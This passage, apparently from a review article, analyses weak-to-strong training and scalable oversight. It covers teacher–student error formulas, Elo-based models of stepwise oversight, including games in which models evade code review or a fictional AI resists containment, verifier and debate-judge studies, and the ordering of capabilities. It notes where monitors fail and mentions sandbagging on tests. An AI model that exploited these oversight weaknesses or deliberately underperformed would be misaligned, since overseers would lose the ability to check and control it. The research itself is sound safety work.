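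Neither version assumes anything about the teacher, but both guarantee a gain only if the student cannot copy the teacher exactly. If the student can learn the teacher's function, it will do so, including the mistakes, and the disagreement will be zero. A student that can express everything its teacher can is stronger in an obvious sense, yet the theorem does not guarantee that it will improve on the teacher. Burns and colleagues raise a related worry about future systems, which will probably be very good at predicting what people think. Such a system could learn to reproduce its human supervisors' errors more easily than the students of 2023 reproduced those of small models.

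### Two models that each lead on one task

The theorem can apply to two incomparable models. Suppose inputs have three independent features, x₁, x₂ and x₃, each with mean 0 and variance 1. Model P can compute weighted sums of x₁ and x₂, and model Q can compute weighted sums of x₂ and x₃. There are two tasks, with correct outputs x₁ + x₂ and x₂ + x₃. When trained on correct answers, P has an error of 0 on the first task and 1 on the second, and Q has the reverse, so neither dominates the other.

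Suppose Q teaches P the first task. Q can't detect x₁, and because it learned from a limited set of examples, it wrongly gives some weight to x₃. Its labels are x₂ + 0.5x₃. Q's error is 1.25, which is 1 for missing x₁ plus 0.25 for including x₃. P can't represent x₃, so the closest function it can learn is x₂. The disagreement between P and Q is 0.25, and P's error is 1, which equals Q's error minus the disagreement.

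On the second task, P can teach Q. If P's labels are x₂ + 0.5x₁, Q learns x₂ and its error is again 1, compared with P's 1.25. Each model has improved on the other's labels, so the weak model on one task is the strong model on the other. The theorem requires only that the student can express the task's target.

The example also shows how limited the gain can be. P could have had an error of 0 on the first task, so it recovered only 20 percent of the gap. It improved only because it couldn't copy one of Q's mistakes. P can represent x₁ but never learns to use it, because Q's labels contain no information about it. *Knowledge Distillation under Teacher Misspecification* (2026) similarly argues that imitation can't recover a factor that the teacher is unable to represent.

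### When the student cannot express the target

Now let P teach Q the first task. P's labels are perfect, but Q can learn only x₂, so the disagreement is 1. The formula would put Q's error at 0 − 1 = −1, but a squared error can't be negative. Q's actual error is 1. All the disagreement is now error, because Q has discarded correct information in P's labels.

Charikar and colleagues saw this when they swapped the roles in a simulation, making an eight-layer network the teacher and a two-layer network the student. The student's disagreement with the teacher matched the accuracy it lost. They then returned the networks to their original roles but cut the data both used to learn their representations from 2,000 examples from each of ten tasks to 250 from each of five. The two-layer teacher now had the better representation, and the eight-layer student lost accuracy by disagreeing with it. The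 researchers conclude that "weak" and "strong" should depend on the quality of a model's representation as well as on how complex a function the model can express.

A student may also get close to the target but not match it exactly. If its best possible error is ε, the guarantee includes a correction that grows with √ε, so even a small ε matters. With a teacher's error of 0.20 and an ε of 0.01, one of the correction terms in the proof is 2√(0.01 × 0.20), or about 0.09. This is larger than the 0.05 improvement in the earlier example, so the theorem no longer guarantees that the student will improve, although it still may.

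The simple formula often fails on real data. Charikar and colleagues trained models to predict properties of molecules, using smaller versions of the student's architecture as teachers. On a dataset called Lipop, the largest teacher's error minus the disagreement was 0.90, but the student's error was 1.07. On ESOL, which measures solubility, the same calculation gave −0.89, although an error can't be negative. Mulgund and Pabbaraju also found that disagreement exceeded the actual gain on language and image tasks. Disagreement and gain matched more closely when they compared both models with the best the student could do instead of with the correct answers.

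The difference between the teacher's error and the disagreement can still help in choosing a teacher. On the Lipop and ESOL datasets, the teacher with the lowest difference produced the best student, but on FreeSolv it did not. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (2026) also proposes choosing teachers by what their students inherit rather than by the teachers' accuracy.

A supervisor who lacks the correct answers can't use this method, because it requires knowing the teacher's true error. The supervisor also can't tell from disagreement alone which side is right. If a system trained on a person's labels keeps disagreeing with that person, it may have corrected the person's mistakes or failed to learn something the person knows.

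### Gains from different features

A student can also outperform its teacher when both have good enough representations for the task. In *Discrepancies are Virtue*, Dong, Li and colleagues (2025) traced this gain to differences between the features the two models use. In their example, the models identify the make of a car from a photograph, and the teacher relies on the car's overall design while the student relies on the logo. Chance errors in the teacher's training labels make it misidentify some designs. Because those mistakes have little to do with logos, they act like random noise in the student's training and average out over many examples.

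The theory treats fine-tuning as linear regression. The teacher's relevant features span d_w dimensions, the student's span d_s, and the two sets overlap in d_o dimensions. The teacher learns from n noisy labels and then labels N new examples for the student. The part of each model's error that comes from the noise is

teacher: σ²d_w / (n − d_w − 1)

student: σ²[d_o + (d_s/N)(d_w − d_o)] / (n − d_w − 1)

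where σ² is the variance of the noise. The student inherits all of the teacher's noise in the overlap. Outside it, the noise shrinks as N grows.

In their simulations, the teacher's features span 200 dimensions and the student's span 100. When the teacher labels 10,000 examples, the student ends up with about 6 percent of the teacher's noise error if their features overlap in 10 dimensions, and about 46 percent if they overlap in 90. The two students have the same number of features and differ only in how much those features resemble the teacher's.

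Weak-to-strong training is not always worthwhile, even when the student outperforms its teacher. Dong and colleagues also trained the student directly on the teacher's small set of original labels. This worked better than learning from the teacher when the overlap was 90, but when it was 10, learning from the teacher worked better if the original set was of moderate size and the teacher labelled enough new examples.

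They found a similar pattern in a test of estimating people's ages from photographs of their faces. One image model learned from each of five teachers, and it tended to recover more of the gap when a smaller share of the teacher's features overlapped with its own. Adding random noise to the training labels also raised the share of the gap it recovered.

This last result suggests caution about human supervision, because averaging removes only errors that look random to the student. When Dong and colleagues reduced the noise in their simulations until it no longer dominated, the student could fail to beat its teacher. People's mistakes are often systematic. If a group of reviewers always overlooks the same kind of security flaw, having them label more code won't teach a student to notice it.

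### Students that are no stronger than their teachers

Some theories drop the assumption that the student is stronger. In one part of *What Makes a Strong Model?* (2026), the student is deliberately weaker than its teacher, for instance because its training stops early. Under certain conditions this limit filters out noise in the teacher's labels, so the student has lower error than the teacher. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) studies a student with exactly the teacher's capacity. This student is limited by the number of labelled examples, and with too few it can't reproduce the teacher exactly.

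Even when two models can be clearly ranked, the stronger student may not improve on its teacher. In *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*, Oliveira and Paquette (2026) define strength as the width of a simple two-layer network, so any two networks can be ranked. In the best case they analyse, the student's error scales as the square of the teacher's, so if the teacher's error falls by a factor of 10, the student's falls by a factor of about 100. With other targets or stopping times, the improvement is smaller or disappears, even if the gap in width is the same.

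"Stronger" can refer to opposite properties. In Dong and colleagues' analysis, a strong student typically needs fewer dimensions to represent a task, which leaves less room for noise. But they note that when the main problem is that the teacher is too simple to fit the target, a student with more dimensions usually has the advantage.

### Learning what only the teacher knows

In all these theories, the student improves by leaving out some of the teacher's mistakes. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) tested whether the student can also pick up knowledge it lacks. They used four teachers with 1 to 3 billion parameters, three students with 7 to 9 billion, and 15 of the language tasks from the 2023 experiment, for 180 training runs in total.

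| Model | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Student before training | 75.1% |
| Teacher | 79.2% |
| Student trained on the teacher's labels | 82.5% |
| Student trained on correct answers | 86.3% |
| Estimated ceiling if the student also used everything the teacher knows | 89.2% |

When training began, the "weak" teacher was 4.1 points more accurate than the "strong" student, because the teacher had already been fine-tuned for the task. Ranking the two models by their scores at that point would have put the teacher first. The student was stronger only in size and in what it could achieve with good training.

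By these averages, the student recovered about 46 percent of the gap between the teacher and a student trained on correct answers. Against the higher ceiling in the last row, it recovered only 33 percent. The original definition of PGR assumes that the teacher adds nothing to what the student could do with correct answers.

To separate the two sources of improvement, Goel and colleagues looked at test questions that either the teacher or a version of the student trained on correct answers got right, but not both. On the questions the teacher got wrong, the student trained on the teacher's labels was right 71.9 percent of the time, so it was drawing on its own knowledge. On those the teacher got right, it was right 42.2 percent of the time. They attribute the second figure to knowledge passed on by the teacher, but some of it may be luck, because the 2023 experiment had turned every language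 dataset into a choice between two answers, and training the same model twice can give different answers to borderline questions.

Students also gained more on tasks where their errors were less like their teachers', with a correlation of −0.85 between similarity and gain. Much of that reflects differences in accuracy, because a student that starts far behind its teacher tends both to differ from it and to have more to gain. Controlling for the accuracy gap weakened the correlation to −0.35, which is still unlikely to be chance. The researchers acknowledge that this does not establish cause, since nobody has a good way to make two models less alike without also changing their capability.

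*Trust Functions* (2026) estimates which of the teacher's labels to trust and trains the student on those. On tests of world knowledge, quantitative reasoning and strategy games, the students matched and sometimes exceeded students trained on correct answers. The method also works in a chain, where each student teaches the next, and this does better than training the last student directly on the first teacher's labels. The 2023 experiment found a clear benefit from such chains only in chess, so the success of chains may depend on filtering out bad labels at each step.

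### More capable models make more similar mistakes

Counting how often two models agree is a poor measure of similarity, because accurate models agree often even if their errors are unrelated. Two independent models with 90 percent accuracy are both right on 81 percent of questions and both wrong on 1 percent, so they match on 82 percent by chance. A measure called *error consistency* corrects for this:

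(observed match − chance match) / (1 − chance match)

If the two models in fact match on 91 percent of questions, their error consistency is (0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.5. Goel and colleagues' own measure, CAPA, follows the same formula, but it counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and uses the probability each model gives to each option.

They applied it to 130 models on two collections of difficult questions, comparing each model with others of similar accuracy from different developers. More capable models made more similar mistakes. If the trend continues, teachers and students will have less to learn from each other as both improve. Shared mistakes also make models less useful for checking each other's outputs, and make a panel of overseers less independent than it looks.

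Capability does not entirely determine how similar two models' failures are. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) measures how differently two models construct their responses by testing how well the responses compress together, after adjusting for their length and the characters they contain. The measure uses only the text of the responses and requires no correct answers. Models that differed more on it shared fewer failures in all ten families of benchmarks, even after the analysis accounted for capability and similarity of meaning. The average association was modest, at −0.216, with a 95 percent interval from −0.309 to −0.122. A developer choosing between two equally accurate teachers could use such a measure to find the one whose mistakes are less likely to match the student's.

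## Does the capability gap predict whether oversight succeeds?

In weak-to-strong training, the overseer supplies labels for another system to learn from, but an overseer can also check a system's work directly. People who plan such checks often assume that the checks become less reliable as the system gets further ahead of its overseer, so a developer can stay safe by keeping the gap between each system and its overseer small. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) quantified this relationship in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* by having language models play oversight games against each other.

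### Oversight as a contest

Each game has an overseer, which tries to catch or contain an opponent, and an opponent, which tries to avoid this. Up to 14 models played both roles, and the researchers recorded how often each overseer beat each opponent. From those results they calculated two Elo ratings for every model in every game, one for each role. If the overseer's rating is E_G and the opponent's is E_H, the usual Elo formula gives

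P(overseer wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400)).

The overseer wins half the time against an opponent with the same rating, 24 percent of the time when the opponent is 200 points ahead, and 9 percent when it is 400 points ahead.

These ratings describe skill in one role of one game. For capability in general, Engels and colleagues use each model's rating on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard based on people's votes between pairs of answers. They call this rating general Elo and write it g. They assume that it determines skill in a game as follows:

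- If g is below some level g₁, the model can't really play, and its skill stays at a minimum.
- Between g₁ and a higher level g₂, skill rises in a straight line with slope α.
- Above g₂, there is nothing more to gain, and skill stays at a maximum.

In one test, models wrote programs to play a simple counting game in which players take turns adding between 1 and 4 to a running total, and whoever reaches 21 wins. As the models' general Elo increased, their programs' ratings were flat, then rose, then levelled off once the models had found the winning strategy. Some of the weaker models did not fit this pattern, perhaps because general Elo is based on people's votes, which reflect what they like in an answer as well as intelligence. If an overseer and its opponent are both on the upper plateau, a gap in general Elo of any size makes no difference to the result.

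### Stepwise oversight as a product

To model stepwise oversight, Engels and colleagues divide the whole gap in general Elo, Δ, into n equal steps. If the first overseer has general Elo x, then in step j, counting from 0, the overseer is at x + jΔ/n and the opponent at x + (j + 1)Δ/n. Every step has to succeed, so the overall chance of success is

P(n) = p_0 × p_1 × … × p_(n−1),

where p_j is the overseer's chance of winning step j, from the Elo formula.

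Adding steps makes the lead at each step smaller, which usually raises the chance that each step succeeds, but also adds chances to fail. If ten steps each have a 95 percent chance of success, the chance that all ten succeed is only 60 percent.

Whether more steps help depends on how far the game favours the overseer. Suppose that each point of general Elo adds one point of skill in both roles, and that an overseer has an advantage of a points over an opponent with the same general Elo. Every step then has the same chance of success, and the product becomes

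P(n) = [1 + 10^((Δ/n − a)/400)]^(−n).

For a total gap of 800 points, this gives:

| Number of steps | Even game (a = 0) | a = 400 | a = 800 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 9% | 50% |
| 2 | 0.8% | 25% | 83% |
| 4 | 0.3% | 33% | 88% |
| 8 | 0.03% | 27% | 87% |

In an even game, dividing the gap into steps makes failure more likely, because the overseer has to win every step and has at most a 50% chance of winning each one, however small the steps are. With an advantage of 400 points, four steps are much better than one but still fail two times in three. When the overseer's advantage is very large, the best number of steps approaches Δ × ln(10)/400, where Δ is the total gap, or about one step for every 174 points of the gap.

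Multiplying the steps' success probabilities assumes that the steps are independent, though Engels and colleagues acknowledge that errors in real oversight could carry over from one step to the next. It also assumes that beating a system in a game is enough to make that system a trustworthy overseer for the next step, although the games test only whether the overseer wins.

### Results from four games

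The four games are a debate in front of a judge; Mafia, a party game in which a group tries to identify a hidden adversary; Backdoor Code, a code-review game; and Wargames, a role-played exercise in containing a fictional AI. The last column below gives the estimated chance that oversight succeeds when the final opponent is 400 general Elo points above the first overseer, with the best number of steps for each game.

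| Game | Overseer's skill as general Elo rises | Opponent's skill as general Elo rises | Success at a gap of 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Rises | Flat | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Rises faster than the opponent's | Rises | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Rises slowly | Rises steeply | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Rises | Mostly flat | 9.4% |

A debate judge who picked a side at random would be right 50 percent of the time, so debate's 51.7 percent is only 3 percent of the way from guessing to perfect judgement. In the other three games, an overseer acting at random would almost never win, so debate's much higher score doesn't show that it is the safest.

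All four figures are extrapolations to a gap of 400 Elo points. The models in the study had general Elos from 1103 to 1377, so no two were more than 274 points apart. The estimates assume that the fitted lines continue straight and that neither side's skill levels off.

In Backdoor Code, the opponents' rating rises steeply with general Elo because more capable models more often produced a valid attempt, meaning one that met the game's technical conditions. Among valid attempts, those from more capable models were no more likely to get past the reviewer. The rating therefore combines the ability to produce a valid attempt with the ability to avoid detection, and only the first clearly improved with general Elo. In debate, the opponents' rating stayed flat, as expected, because two equally persuasive debaters argue against each other. The judge's skill rose with general Elo on three of the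 four sets of questions but was mostly flat on the fourth, BoolQ.

### Where the single scale comes in

In this model, only general Elo ranks all the systems on a single scale. It determines the capability gap, the size of each step and which system oversees which. The rest of the model depends on the role and the game, so the results already depart from a single scale. If general Elo were also a system's skill in both roles of every game, an overseer facing an opponent 400 points ahead would win 9.1 percent of the time in all four games. The estimates for Backdoor Code and Wargames are close to that, but for different reasons, since opponents improve steeply in one game and hardly at all in the other.

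The size of the gap isn't enough to predict the result even within one game. On the sloping parts of the lines, let the overseer's skill be c_G + m_G g and the opponent's c_H + m_H g. If the overseer's general Elo is g and the opponent's is g + Δ, the opponent's lead in skill is

(c_H − c_G) + m_H Δ + (m_H − m_G) g.

The last term disappears only if the two slopes are equal. Otherwise, the overseer's chance of winning at a given gap is different for weak and strong pairs. Suppose the opponent's slope is 2, the overseer's is 1, and the two are evenly matched at some gap. If both gain 200 points of general Elo, the gap stays the same, but the opponent's lead in skill grows by 200 points and the overseer's chance of winning falls from 50 to 24 percent.

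If the opponent's slope is zero, as in debate, the term with Δ disappears too, so the result depends on how good the judge is and not on how far ahead the debaters are. A developer using such a game would learn more by measuring the judge's ability than by measuring the gap.

### When one model reads another's answers

In *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, Gorbett and Jana (2026) tested whether the gap in accuracy between two models predicts how well one, the verifier, detects the other's errors. The verifier reads the other model's answer without generating any text. The researchers calculated its perplexity on that answer, which is higher when the verifier assigns the answer a lower probability, and treated high perplexity as a sign of error. They measured success by AUC, here the chance that a wrong answer has higher perplexity than a right one.

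The seven models had between 270 million and 8 billion parameters. Here the capability gap is the verifier's accuracy on a benchmark minus the accuracy of the model it checks, so it is specific to the task, unlike general Elo.

| Benchmark | Rank correlation between gap and error detection | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (multiple-choice knowledge) | 0.12 | 0.71 |
| TriviaQA (open-ended trivia) | 0.63 | 0.03 |
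| GSM8K (school mathematics) | −0.22 | 0.43 |

On MMLU, verifiers with a lead of 6 points did as well as those with a lead of 47. The best results came from pairing models of similar size from different families. Qwen2.5-7B had an AUC of 0.90 when checking OLMo-7B, with a gap of about 15 points, compared with 0.84 when checking the much smaller Qwen2.5-0.5B, with a gap of 30 points.

Gorbett and Jana suggest that models from different families make different confident mistakes on multiple-choice questions, so one model assigns low probability to the other's errors even if it isn't much more accurate. On open-ended trivia, detecting errors depends more on whether the verifier can answer the question correctly. On TriviaQA, pairs with large capability gaps had an average AUC of 0.78, compared with 0.59 for pairs with small gaps.

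The contrast between the benchmarks is less certain than the two correlations suggest. The study has at most 15 pairs per benchmark, and many share a model. By a rough calculation, the 95 percent interval around the MMLU correlation runs from about −0.4 to 0.6, so a moderate correlation is still possible. No verifier was less accurate than the model it checked, so the study shows that a verifier doesn't always need to be much more accurate than that model, but it doesn't show that a weaker overseer would do as well. Xu (2026), in *The Oversight Gap*, also detected no link between capability and performance among nine safety monitors, though a sample that small could reveal only a very strong link.

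The verifier's checking method also matters. On GSM8K, perplexity gave an average AUC of only 0.62 among pairs with a gap of more than 5 points. Having the verifier solve each problem and comparing its answer with the first model's raised the average to 0.90 but took more compute.

### Checking an answer and producing one

Some answers are much easier to check than to find. Solving a large Sudoku can require a long search, but anyone can check a completed grid by looking for repeated numbers. An overseer that couldn't solve the puzzle could still reliably judge the solution. But to check an answer such as the date of a treaty, an overseer with no reference book has to know the date already.

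The overseer also needs to know the method of checking. Multiplying two n-by-n matrices A and B in the ordinary way takes about n³ multiplications, and checking a proposed product C by redoing the work takes just as many. In the 1970s the computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds found a quicker test, which is to choose a random list r of zeros and ones and compare A(Br) with Cr. The test takes about 3n² multiplications and misses a wrong product at most half the time, so ten repetitions miss it less than once in a thousand. Two overseers who multiply equally well could therefore differ greatly in what they can check if only one of them knows this test.

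When no such method exists, an overseer may have to work out its own answer and compare. *Competence, Not Accuracy* (2026) models judges this way for questions with a single right answer and no outside evidence. The judge finds the right answer with probability c, independently of the system it is checking. Suppose the question has four options and the judge's mistakes are spread evenly over the three wrong ones. A judge with c = 0.7 then accepts 70 percent of right answers and 10 percent of wrong ones. The accuracy of the system it checks doesn't affect either figure.

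Such a judge can improve the work of a more accurate system. If the system is right 90 percent of the time, the judge accepts 64 percent of its answers, and 98 percent of the accepted answers are right, though the judge also rejects many right answers. If the judge shares half of the system's mistakes, it accepts half of the wrong answers instead of a tenth, and only 93 percent of the accepted answers are right. In this example, shared mistakes do more damage than the judge's lower accuracy.

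*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) measured the same kind of improvement for 37 models on nine benchmarks. The improvement is the share of accepted answers that are right minus the solver's accuracy, which would be about 8 points for the independent judge above. Models that solved more problems were generally more accurate verifiers, but also more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves or from models in their own family. The improvement was largest when solver and verifier came from different families, and it was smaller the more alike their solutions were.

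Verification helped more with Sudoku, logic puzzles and mathematics than with tests of factual knowledge, where checking an answer requires much the same knowledge as giving it. Even with facts, though, models can be better at checking than at answering. *The Future of Facts* (2026) found this in experiments with invented facts, but only within a certain range of exposure to them during training. It also cites research on other kinds of task where models were better at producing answers than at checking them.

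### Hard problems and strong systems

An overseer's chance of catching an error depends in practice on the strength of the system being checked. It would not if overseers only compared answers and made independent mistakes. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 models check each other's solutions on 12 benchmarks. In mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68 percent of the wrong solutions written by Llama-3.1-8B but only 17 percent of those written by Qwen3-32B. Similarities between the two Qwen models, which come from the same developer, may explain part of the drop, but nearly every verifier showed the same pattern. Weaker models often contradicted themselves or made other visible slips, while stronger models tended to make one early mistake and then reason consistently from it.

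This is evidence that the overseen system's capability matters, as the idea of a gap implies. But making the overseer more capable did not always compensate. Overall, models that solved more problems were better at checking, though the relation depended on how hard the problems were:

- On problems of medium difficulty, checking improved steadily with solving ability, with a correlation above 0.9.
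- On easy problems, the improvement became much steeper once a verifier could solve about 90 percent of the problems.
- On hard problems, better solvers were hardly better at checking. In mathematics, accuracy levelled off at about 65 percent, where guessing would give 50, and in the other subjects it stayed flat.

Zhou, Xu and colleagues found that verifiers often worked out their own solution for comparison. When verifiers rejected correct answers to hard problems, 39 percent of those rejections involved a mistake in the verifier's own solution. With strong systems or very hard problems, replacing a 7-billion-parameter verifier with GPT-4o made little difference, and neither raised accuracy by more than about 10 points. People most want help with oversight in these conditions. However, the models are now old, and problems that were hard for them may be only moderately hard for current ones.

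*Hard2Verify* (2025) reports a more hopeful result for advanced mathematics. Three leading models wrote solutions and then checked their own steps. The share of steps they judged correctly was consistently higher than the share they had written correctly, which suggests that an overseer may not need to be as capable as the system it checks. However, a model could make the two shares equal by approving every step without reading it. The higher share therefore means only that the models rejected more bad steps than good ones, and they could still have missed many errors.

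### General capability as a guide to judging

A developer choosing an overseer often has a model's leaderboard score but no test of how well it judges. For models designed to make quick decisions, that score can predict judging accuracy very well. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) found that, across 12 such models, scores on a general index with no judging tasks correlated at 0.96 with accuracy in choosing the better of two answers. The correlation was 0.89 when three closely related models were excluded.

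Judgements about safety were harder to predict. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026) found that models' general and multilingual knowledge correlated with their judging performance, at an average of 0.62 on one task and 0.68 on another, but their ability to follow instructions did not correlate significantly. The model Tiny-Aya ranked first on a Korean knowledge test but was the worst judge of safety on a set of Korean examples. Some models that behaved safely were poor at recognising unsafe answers from other models.

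Small models can also be good judges in one field and poor in another. The best judges in *SLMJury* (2026) were 92 to 97 percent accurate on mathematics but only 76 to 80 percent on HellaSwag, a test of common sense. The difference in accuracy between mathematics and general subjects ranged from under 10 percentage points to nearly 40, depending on the model family. *SLMJury* concludes that the range of fields a judge covers matters more than its number of parameters.

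### Judges of different strength in debate

Research on debate began with the hope that two capable systems, by exposing each other's errors, could help a much less capable judge. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tested this on nine tasks with Gemini Pro 1.5 as the debaters and four models as judges. More capable models were, roughly, better judges. But the benefit of debate did not rise or fall steadily with the gap. On text questions where the judge had the same information as the debaters, the results were:

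| Judge | Capability compared with the debaters | Effect of debate compared with answering alone |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | Much weaker | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Weaker | Slightly better |
| Gemini Pro 1.0 | Weaker | No clear difference |
| Gemini Pro 1.5 | The same model | Worse |

Kenton and colleagues suspect that Gemma 7B was too weak to learn much from the arguments, and that the arguments added little for a judge as capable as the debaters. On other tasks, only the debaters could read an article containing the answer. Debate helped every judge except Gemma 7B on these tasks, but all four judges did better when they could read the article themselves. Part of what looks like a capability gap may therefore be a difference in access to information, which a developer can remove without a stronger overseer.

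Debate also did better than having a single model argue for an answer, but the comparison favored debate because the single model had to defend the wrong answer half the time. When the more capable model could choose its own side, judges were much better at noticing a wrong choice if a second model argued against it. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) tests this narrower use of debate, where a judge checks another model's answer with help from a critic, and reports a benefit for weak judges.

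The best form of oversight can change with the judge's strength. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) compares debate with a procedure in which two models work through their disagreement together. For one pair of models, the collaborative procedure did 6.3 percent better than debate when the judges were weakest, but 3.7 and 2.8 percent worse with two groups of stronger judges. The weaker judges seemed to find an agreed answer easier to check than two opposing arguments, while the stronger ones could learn from the opposing arguments.

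Judges may also differ in ways that capability scores don't measure. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) found that people corrected their mistaken judgements after watching debates but weaker AI models did not. The study used the same debater for all judges and measured each judge's accuracy on the topic beforehand. It did not report the debater's own accuracy, because arguing persuasively for a statement the debater knows is false takes more than knowing the answer. If people and weaker models respond to arguments differently, success rates measured with model judges, including those in the debate game of Engels and colleagues, may not apply to human overseers even when the capability gap is the same.

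## Oversight guarantees without a total order

The formula for stepwise oversight that Engels and colleagues proposed is an exact version of a common argument for relying on weaker overseers. The argument has four premises:

1. All the systems lie on one scale of capability.
2. Developers know where the overseer and the system it checks are on that scale.
3. The chance that oversight succeeds depends on the gap between the two.
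4. A chain of small gaps leads from an overseer that people already trust to the system they want to check.

If all four are true, a developer can make every gap small enough for a reliable check, and each system that passes can check the next. If the systems form only a partial order, parts of this argument fail, but some narrower guarantees still hold.

### Is there one scale?

A single scale is a good approximation for comparing AI models. The largest dimension accounts for 75 to 79 percent of the variance in the best recent studies, and a model with a large lead is usually at least as capable in every respect. Indices that put every model on one scale, such as Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, therefore correctly order models with very different scores in nearly every respect.

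The approximation is much worse when people are on the scale too, as current policy proposals require. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which Sam Altman and Greg Brockman published on 30 November 2026, calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes "relative to people". Developers would also have to show that they had sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. In a short commentary on the post, Downes (2026) dismisses the proposal as a way of saying there are no limits.

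How a system's capability compares with people's depends on the ability measured. By August 2026 the best models had outscored every group of people on tests of scientific knowledge but were still behind experts on abstract puzzles. A limit at the level of human experts would already have stopped development if it were based on scientific knowledge, but would not yet apply if it were based on abstract puzzles. Setting a separate limit for each ability would avoid this problem.

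### Are the positions known?

Developers can often estimate a model's position before they finish training it. Kaplan, who wants any limit based on pretraining loss to be combined with other measures, notes that loss can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But any measure can mislead. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) argue in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* that a limit on loss would be good, but not as good as other ways of slowing development. One of their worries is that developers could game the limit. They think it would surely be possible to build an extremely capable model that never used the letter Z, and such a model would presumably score badly at predicting ordinary text. A model might also hide its abilities by deliberately doing badly on tests, which evaluators call *sandbagging*.

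Modest errors in ranking systems can have large effects on a chain of oversight steps. Suppose a developer believes that an overseer is 200 Elo points behind the system it checks, but the true gap could be anywhere from 100 to 300. By the usual Elo formula, the overseer's chance of success is between 15 and 36 percent. If the same error affects three steps in a row, the chance that all three succeed is between 0.3 and 4.7 percent.

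### Does the gap determine success?

The relation between the capability gap and the overseer's success differs between oversight games, but a developer can measure it for the game in question, as Engels and colleagues recommend. They also advise choosing games that favour the overseer at equal capability, and where the overseer's skill rises steeply with general capability but the opponent's hardly rises.

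Their theory also implies, in a result they call counterintuitive, that a chain of oversight steps can be more likely to succeed when the gap in general Elo is larger. Suppose that each point of general Elo adds one point of skill in both roles, and that the final system is 300 points better at evading oversight than the first overseer is at providing it. A single check then succeeds 15 percent of the time, whatever the gap in general Elo. With a general gap of 500 points, the best chain has two steps and succeeds 18 percent of the time. With a general gap of 1,000 points, the best chain has six steps and succeeds 76 percent of the time.

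The larger general gap makes oversight easier because the 300-point gap in the game is fixed. An opponent with the same general Elo as its overseer must then be much worse at the game, so the overseer has a big advantage at every short step. The premise is therefore more plausible if "gap" means the gap in the skills that the check tests, which a general index does not measure.

### Small steps are the least likely to be ordered

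On a single scale, smaller steps between systems can improve a chain's odds when the game favours the overseer. But smaller steps also make it less likely that the later system is better at every task. Suppose the final system's average lead over the first overseer on ten tasks is three times the spread of its leads across them. It is then almost certainly better at all ten. If the developer divides that lead into three equal steps and the spread stays the same, each system has only an 18 percent chance of being better than the one before it at all ten tasks, according to the formula Φ(δ/s)^d.

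An overseer that leads on some tasks can check those tasks well, but the danger is on the task where it is furthest behind. The largest of ten independent draws from a standard bell curve is about 1.5 on average, so the overseer's worst deficit is about 1.5 spreads more than its average deficit. Dividing the lead by three cuts the average deficit from 3 spreads to 1, but the worst deficit only from about 4.5 to 2.5. More steps would bring the worst deficit closer to 1.5 spreads, but never below that.

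A developer can reduce the spread by building the chain from close relatives, such as successive versions of one model. If differences accumulate at random between versions, the spread for each step of a three-step chain is the whole chain's spread divided by √3. Each system then has a 65 percent chance of being better than the one before it at all ten tasks. But closely related models tend to share mistakes, so the overseers in such a chain may miss the same things.

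### Equal overall, unequal where it counts

An overall rating can hide an overseer's weakness in one domain. For example, all four systems in a three-step chain could have the same overall rating, which is the average of their ratings for oversight in code and in chemistry. At each step, the overseer could still be rated 200 points higher in code than the system it checks and 200 points lower in chemistry.

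| Rating used | Overseer's lead at each step | Success at one step | Success at all three steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 0 | 50% | 0.50³ = 12.5% |
| Code | +200 | 76% | 0.76³ = 44% |
| Chemistry | −200 | 24% | 0.24³ = 1.4% |

The last system in the chain is 600 points ahead of the first overseer in chemistry and 600 behind in code, though both have the same overall rating. If the overseer at the second step led in chemistry instead of code, the chain would succeed in chemistry 4.4 percent of the time.

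For a single check on an even mix of code and chemistry, the right figure is the average chance of success, 50 percent. If a mistake would do harm only in chemistry, or if the system can choose where to misbehave, the right figure is the chance of success in chemistry, 24 percent. If each step has to succeed in both domains, and the two results are independent, the chance is 18 percent for one step and 0.6 percent for three.

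The overall rating does not even predict the average success rate of chains correctly. If half of all chains deal only with code and half only with chemistry, 23 percent of them succeed, but the overall rating predicts 12.5 percent. An overall rating can therefore make oversight look more dangerous than it is on average and much safer than it is in the worst case.

### Claims about one task at a time

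A developer can make some guarantees without ranking the systems. For example, tests might show that a particular reviewer, with a fixed set of tools and an hour for each change, finds at least 95 percent of the security flaws that testers plant in a particular model's code. This claim can be true whether the reviewer is stronger than the model, weaker or incomparable. But it covers only that kind of flaw and that model, and the developer has to test it again when the reviewer or the model changes.

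Trust can also grow one task at a time. *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, from the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, considers how people might eventually leave AI systems to do nearly all the work of making their successors safe and handling other major risks. Redwood thinks people will probably hand over some tasks completely long before they hand over everything. If an AI system were trustworthy in every respect except making strategic choices, people could keep making those choices until a later system was good enough. Such a chain passes on particular tasks, so it doesn't require each system to be stronger overall than the last.

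A per-task claim should also say how often the task will come up. Engels and colleagues define a *control half-life*, the time after which the chance that oversight has never failed falls to one half. If each check fails with probability p, independently of the others, and the checks are τ apart, the half-life is

τ × log(1/2) / log(1 − p).

With p at 1 percent and one check a month, the half-life is 69 months. With one check a day, it is 69 days.

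### The weakest relevant skill

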